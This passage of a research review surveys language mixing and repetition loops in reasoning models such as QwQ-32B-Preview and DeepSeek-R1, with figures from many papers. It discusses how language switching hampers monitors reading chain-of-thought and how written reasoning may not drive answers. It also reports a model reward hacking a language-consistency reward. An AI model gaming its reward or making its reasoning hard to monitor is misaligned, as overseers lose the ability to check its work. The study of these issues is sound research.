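| Hindi | 35% | 59% | 39% |
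| Japanese | 32% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 56% | 65% |

Restricting the model to Latin letters helped a great deal with Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts, while restricting it to Hindi's own script cut accuracy on Hindi prompts to 5%. But a model that can write only Latin letters is probably reasoning in English, so the improvement is evidence for using a language the model knows well rather than for mixing languages. Allowing both Latin letters and Chinese characters did no better than allowing Latin letters alone.

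The Chinese prompts come closest to repeating Li and colleagues' test. On these prompts, ruling out Latin letters lowered scores by one point on average, though R1-70B's score rose by two. The models and tasks differ from theirs, and logic puzzles need few technical terms, but the result makes it harder to treat the Preview's 5.6-point loss as a general rule.

Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which shows the tokens a model's intermediate layers would predict. For Hindi prompts, R1-70B's intermediate layers mostly predicted Latin-script tokens, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common in both the layers' predictions and the written reasoning. This suggests that the model switches to English because much of its processing is already biased toward it.

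### The case that mixing hurts

In *Logic-RL* (February 2025), Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same type of puzzle. They found that answers containing words from other languages generally earned lower rewards than answers without them, and concluded that mixing languages "significantly decreases reasoning ability".

The evidence shows only a correlation between mixing and wrong answers. A hard puzzle could cause both, and the Preview's tendency to change language when it fails to make progress would produce this pattern. Xie and colleagues also found that Chinese words became more common during training, although all the training data was in English. If mixing lowered the reward, reinforcement learning should have made it rarer. Perhaps mixed answers occur mostly on hard puzzles, where all answers score badly, and score no worse than other answers to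 the same puzzle.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analyzed 80,532 responses in seven languages and tried to control for difficulty. The odds of being correct were about 1.5 times as high for responses that reasoned mainly in English as for those that reasoned mainly in the prompt's language. Among mixed responses, an even balance of languages and accurate word choice were associated with correct answers, while frequent switching was associated with wrong ones. They also found that models often switch languages to translate or quote part of the question.

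This makes the dispute easier to understand, since "mixing" covers both translating a Swahili question into English and changing language every few words. The finding is still a correlation, as is the result in *x1* (2026), where responses with increased mixing showed a slightly larger net benefit than those with decreased mixing (0.85% against 0.11% on one mathematics test and 0.26% against 0.21% on another).

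### What a reader loses

People read a model's chain of thought to see how it reached an answer and to catch mistakes or misbehavior. A complete change of language makes this harder, though a stray "undefined" hardly interferes. In the Preview, the language tends to change when the model is stuck, which is where a checker most needs to follow the argument. Someone who reads only the final answer may never notice the change.

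*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a legibility score of zero to any reasoning that leaves the prompt's language, even English reasoning about a Chinese question, because a monitor should flag unexpected switching. The paper acknowledges that this rule may not suit translation tasks or models that normally reason in another language. Applied literally, the rule would give zero to most of the Preview's Chinese answers, including those where the only English is a heading.

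Even when a model reasons in a single language, its answer may not depend much on the reasoning it writes. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning short or inserted errors to see whether the answer changed. They found that the models relied on the written reasoning more in some languages than in others. A readable chain of thought in Thai may have less influence on the answer than one in English.

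### The price of staying in one language

Developers can train models to keep to the prompt's language, and several groups have measured how much this hurts performance. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, used a much stricter reward than DeepSeek's. If a detector finds any language other than the prompt's in the reasoning or the answer, the response gets a reward of −1, however good the answer is.

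Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, none of its responses stayed in the prompt's language, and its accuracy was 50.0%. Adding the strict language reward kept 99.2% of responses in the prompt's language but lowered accuracy to 31.7%. The researchers recovered some of the loss by also rewarding reasoning whose intermediate results matched the model's own English reasoning. After two rounds of this training, which they call M-Thinker, a 7-billion-parameter version kept 99.4% of responses in the prompt's language and reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 65.9% accuracy after one round of training on correctness alone.

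Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, reduced the loss of accuracy further by introducing the target language gradually. Their model receives a small bonus when the share of its reasoning steps in the target language reaches a threshold, which rises from 10% to 95% during training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.3% on a mathematics test over the same five languages, with at least 95% of its steps in the target language. Training on correctness alone gave 40.0%. When they reproduced M-Thinker, they found it more prone to reward hacking, in which the model receives the language reward without properly keeping to the language.

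Other developers have designed the penalty differently. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), if a response to an English prompt contains any non-English token, it gets a score 10 points below the lowest in its batch. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes multiplying the reward by a language term instead of adding one, so a correct answer in the wrong language can lose its reward. The larger of the paper's two models ended within 1.20 points of its earlier benchmark average while reasoning in Cantonese.

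Rewarding a model for reasoning in a particular language also works only if the model sometimes does so, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), one model still reasoned in English after about 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning, except when a task explicitly asked for Japanese. Another model, which had extra pretraining on Japanese text, reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps.

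### Figures from 2026

Newer models still switch languages. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told five open reasoning models to reason and answer in the language of the question, using mathematics problems in eight languages and at four levels of difficulty. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a later Qwen model, never reasoned in Arabic when the question was in Arabic. On the hardest problems, the language consistency of its reasoning fell below 90% in five of the eight languages, but that of its final answers was at least 90% in all eight.

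The most abrupt change was in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On easy Bengali problems, 97.9% of its reasoning was in Bengali. At the next difficulty level, that share fell to 1.6%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, although the problems were harder. On Swahili problems, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the model stopped reasoning in Swahili. These figures record the main language of each chain of thought, so they measure reasoning in the wrong language more than mixing languages within a chain.

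Shafique and Marchisio also tested compressed copies of two models. The average share of reasoning in the requested language changed by between −6.75 and +4.28 points, depending on the model and the compression method, so compression can either lower or raise that share. This is relevant to the reports from the Preview's first users, although the study didn't include the Preview.

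## 2025 and 2026: why reasoning models loop

A month after the Preview's release, before anyone had counted its loops, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) published *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, which measured how much the model kept writing once it had an answer.

When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 after 39 tokens and then wrote another 862. It gave the answer 13 times. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. Chen and colleagues sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, so six solutions repeated an earlier one.

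They call this overthinking, and found it in milder form across three sets of mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, gave one solution per problem:

| Test | Preview: solutions | Preview: tokens | Llama: tokens | Preview: accuracy | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school) | 3.5 | 742 | 166 | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.1 | 773 | 220 | 94.8% | 92.6% |
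| MATH-500 (competitions) | 3.2 | 2,408 | 553 | 93.0% | 75.4% |

On the elementary problems, QwQ-32B-Preview used more than four times as many tokens and scored 1.3 points higher. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already had it.

Chen and colleagues then trained the Preview on its own correct responses with the redundant solutions removed. This shortened its output on MATH-500 by 48.6% without lowering accuracy.

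### Twenty-five ideas in one solution

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (January 2025) described a different fault, underthinking, in which a model drops a promising idea before working it out. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 hard problems from MATH-500, GPQA and AIME. They then used a language model to split each response into separate lines of thought, with expressions such as "alternatively" as markers.

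In one response, the Preview went through 25 thoughts in 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess. Its first thought, finished after 411 tokens, was already a workable approach. On average, wrong answers had 418% more switches between thoughts and 225% more tokens than correct ones.

Hard problems could cause both the switching and the wrong answers. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues had two models distilled from R1 judge whether each abandoned thought could have led to the right answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that passed. But when tested, this method wrongly passed about 18% of bad thoughts. If such errors were independent, a response with ten bad thoughts would still have an 87% chance of containing one that passed. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models abandoned promising thoughts.

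Their other experiment is more convincing, because it changed the switching directly. They subtracted 3 from the scores of switching words during the first 600 tokens of each thought. At a temperature of 1, that divides the odds of such a word by about 20. These are the results for the Preview, averaged over 32 responses per problem:

| Test | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words | Switching words with penalty |
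|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |

Accuracy rose on all three tests, so some of the switching probably did harm. But it rose most on AIME, where the penalty removed the fewest switching words. If switching between ideas were the main reason for the Preview's mistakes, the large cut in switching words on GPQA should have raised accuracy more than it did.

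QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview, also abandons ideas early. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted very short thoughts in six reasoning models and found the most in QwQ-32B. Its remedy uses a second model to score each abandoned thought. If the score is high, the software rewinds the response to that point and inserts a sentence telling the model to continue with the idea. This raised QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2025 from 63.3% to 73.3%, equivalent to three more problems out of 30.

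### Counting loops

Needless confirmation, switching between ideas and looping all produce long responses, but they are different faults. In the 2 + 3 response, the model has the answer and keeps confirming it. In the response with 25 thoughts, it keeps switching ideas without finishing any. In a loop, as in the Preview's response about the card game, it returns to the same steps or sentences. Length alone can't distinguish these faults. For example, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from a definition of overthinking based on output length, under which an endless loop is a very long answer.

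*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. This definition misses the Preview's attempts at the parentheses puzzle, as well as any response that repeats the same reasoning in different words. Counting any 10-token sequence that appears ten times raises QwQ-32B's looping rate from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases that Pipis and colleagues inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model needed repeatedly.

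They tested nine reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. At temperature zero, QwQ-32B looped in 4% of responses. Two smaller models distilled from it looped more often, OpenThinker3-1.5B in 30% of responses and a 7-billion-parameter model in 10%. Responses to the same problem are very similar at temperature zero, so QwQ-32B's 4% may come from only a few problems.

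Loops, like language mixing, were more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest third of problems and 13% of responses to the easiest third. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would now present it, and these loops were more common on problems they could solve.

A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. In one test case, they cut off a response by the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, just before its final loop, then had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and QwQ-32B never did. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of QwQ-32B's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, compared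 with one of the student's 50.

### A hard step beside an easy one

Suppose at some point in a solution the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn because the text to restate is already in the solution, but the right step is harder to learn. If the student can't tell it from four other plausible steps, training spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, so each gets 0.7/5 = 0.14.

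Greedy decoding now picks the backward step for the student, because 0.3 is more than 0.14, although it would have picked the forward step for the teacher. The student then returns to the same point with much the same probabilities and goes back again. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause this loop, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23, still less than 0.3.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small model that had to navigate a graph with five branches. With greedy decoding, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%.

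The same numbers show what temperature does. The table applies the temperature formula to the student's six options, assuming that its probabilities stay the same on every visit:

| Temperature | Backward step | Right step | Chance of ten backward steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 12% | 1 in 6,400 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 1 in 170,000 |

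A temperature of 0.6 nearly eliminates the loop, but the student still takes the right step only 12% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher. No temperature can fix this, because the student gives the right step and the four wrong ones the same score. It escapes the loop mostly by taking wrong steps, some of which it must later undo. In a version of the graph task that included such exploration, the small model needed an average of 67.4 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner needed 24.6. OpenThinker3's students likewise stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B.

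### The same wrong turn

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. Suppose five branches are equally good and the teacher picks among them at random. The student should give each a probability of 0.2, but it makes small errors, so one branch might get 0.22 and another 0.18. These errors tend to persist, so the student usually favors the same branch when it returns to the same decision. Under greedy decoding, even a small preference is enough to make it choose that branch every time.

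In the graph task, the small model's first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Its second choice was the same on 60%, although greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model can't be keeping the same preferences only because it copies what it has just done. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 44% of cases. All the higher temperatures tested raised this to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the responses were as short as the teacher's. Raising the temperature works well here because the underlying errors are small.

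OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a real AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake several more times. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that such examples resemble their mechanisms but do not prove that these explain loops in full-sized models.

### The recommended settings

Developers' advice to users fits this account. The *DeepSeek-R1* model card recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent the "endless repetitions" that DeepSeek had also reported in R1-Zero. For QwQ-32B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 95% of the total probability.

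*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that top-p sampling can trap a model in a loop. Each repetition makes the next one more probable. With top-p set to 0.95, once the repeated token's probability reaches 95%, top-p discards every alternative and the model must repeat that token. A low temperature makes this happen sooner. By the paper's formula, if a temperature of 0.6 is applied before top-p, the model's original probability for the token only has to reach about 85%. Without top-p or a similar cutoff, the model always has some chance of escaping the loop, though it can be tiny.

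Chen and Wang tested eleven models of up to 9 billion parameters by feeding them text repeated up to 200 times. With a top-p of 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, had no exit during the last ten repetitions. They did not test QwQ-32B, but the calculation applies to any model with these settings.

### LoopBench

Ordinary tests rarely provoke loops in the better models, so *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke them. It has 100 problems of each of seven types, including long division, square roots to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The model is also told to write out every step. LoopBench rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of how often loops occur in everyday use. QwQ-32B looped in 30% of its LoopBench responses and in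 none of its responses on AIME 2025.

Duan and colleagues counted repeated digits and repeated statements separately:

| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.76% | 0.57% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.29% | 5.77% |
| R1-32B (distilled from R1) | 14.00% | 36.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.00% | 0.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.43% | 0.29% |

QwQ-32B and the ordinary chat model, Instruct, got stuck repeating digits equally often, but QwQ-32B repeated statements ten times as often. Digit loops are a general weakness in long calculations, where a correct answer may contain long runs of repeating digits. Statement loops are much more typical of reasoning models. The two models are the same size and share an ancestor, but Qwen did not build QwQ-32B from Instruct, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

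### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and size. Neither group tested the Preview, so even a settled answer would not give its looping rate. Their figures for models built on Qwen suggest that the disagreement is partly about what to count:

| Models | Parameters | Pipis: loops on AIME | Duan: repeated statements | Duan: repeated digits |
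|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% | – | – |
| | 7 billion | 49% | 44.86% | 17.14% |
| | 14 billion | – | 37.14% | 19.14% |
| | 32 billion | 37% | 36.00% | 14.00% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | – | 10.43% | 18.86% |
| | 14 billion | – | 5.43% | 21.99% |
| | 32 billion | – | 4.29% | 26.43% |

Within both families, Duan and colleagues' figures for repeated statements fall as the models get larger. The figures for repeated digits don't follow this pattern, and in the Qwen3 models they rise, which hides the decline in repeated statements in the totals.

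Across families, though, size is a poor guide to how often models loop. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 repeated statements in 6.29% of responses, far less often than the older R1-32B did. Training evidently mattered more than size in that comparison, which fits Pipis and colleagues' emphasis on errors in learning.

### From impasse to loop

Duan and colleagues examined how statement loops develop in R1-14B and Qwen3-8B. The model first reaches an impasse, where it can't solve the problem but doesn't stop. It then produces a surge of sentences that begin with words such as "But" and "Wait". These sentences repeat the same content in different words, and the model starts repeating itself word for word only later.

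Once a model starts repeating itself, attention keeps the loop going. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the model's choice of the next one. In these models, most of the weight falls on the beginning of the text and roughly the last 128 tokens. When the recent text consists of repetitions, the model predicts the next token largely from them, and assigns its prediction a higher probability with each repetition.

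The surge in words like "Wait" before a loop is well documented, but it may be a symptom of the impasse rather than a cause of the loop. A direct test would suppress these words and count the loops. In the closest experiment on the Preview, Wang and colleagues penalized words that signal a change of approach, but they measured accuracy instead of loops.

The surge gives some warning of a loop. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score each sentence from the model's internal activations, and their detector raised an alarm when high scores accumulated. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses, which is a serious drawback where loops are rare. If 5% of responses looped, and a detector caught 72% of them with a 30% false alarm rate, only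 about one alarm in nine would be correct. Stopping the model at every alarm would throw away many good answers.

### Loops and remedies in 2026

Users still report loops in newer models. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user describes a model that finishes writing a large file, then starts over with a different approach, several times. It also calls the same tool with the same parameters dozens of times. The user tried the recommended settings and several compressed versions of the model without lasting success. This is one user's experience, but it shows that loops can waste tool calls as well as text.

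Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for general tasks in thinking mode with its 2026 model Qwen3.5-4B. For precise coding, it recommends a temperature of 0.6 and no presence penalty. Doubleword, which hosts the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, also uses a presence penalty of 1.5 to discourage endless repetition, and repeats Qwen's earlier warning about language mixing at higher values.

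A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared, so a strong enough loop can outlast it. By Chen and Wang's formula, with a top-p of 0.95, a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, the exit still closes at the latest when the probability q of the repeated token satisfies

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 1.5

which gives a q of about 98.8%. Their alternative is a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. They added it to DRY, a widely used sampler that penalizes repeated passages but can miss loops full of line breaks, colons or quotation marks. In 1,800 responses with structured formats such as lists, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to zero.

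The penalty also has to cover enough of the preceding text. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a reasoning model with most of its specialized subnetworks removed. A presence penalty of 1.5 over the last 20,480 tokens cut the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 44 to 25 and raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86. The server's default window of 64 tokens was shorter than many of the repeated blocks. The paper also proposes generating a new response when one loops, since another random sample may not loop.

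Stronger penalties can damage text that needs repetition, such as code. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a repetition penalty of 1.15 reduced loops in several cases and left code unharmed. With the penalty at 1.30, the model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, with increasingly broken syntax. As an alternative, the paper proposes a small edit to the model's weights that removes some loops without a penalty.

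Other researchers try to prevent loops during training. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) adds a penalty to the reinforcement learning reward when the share of repeated word sequences in a response passes a threshold. Unlike DeepSeek's language consistency reward, this penalizes loops directly.

Pipis and colleagues instead changed their small model's training examples. When the examples slightly favored branches not yet visited, greedy decoding no longer looped and always reached the goal. For full-sized models, they suggest adding short hints at the steps in a teacher model's reasoning that are hard for the student model to predict, but they have not tested this.
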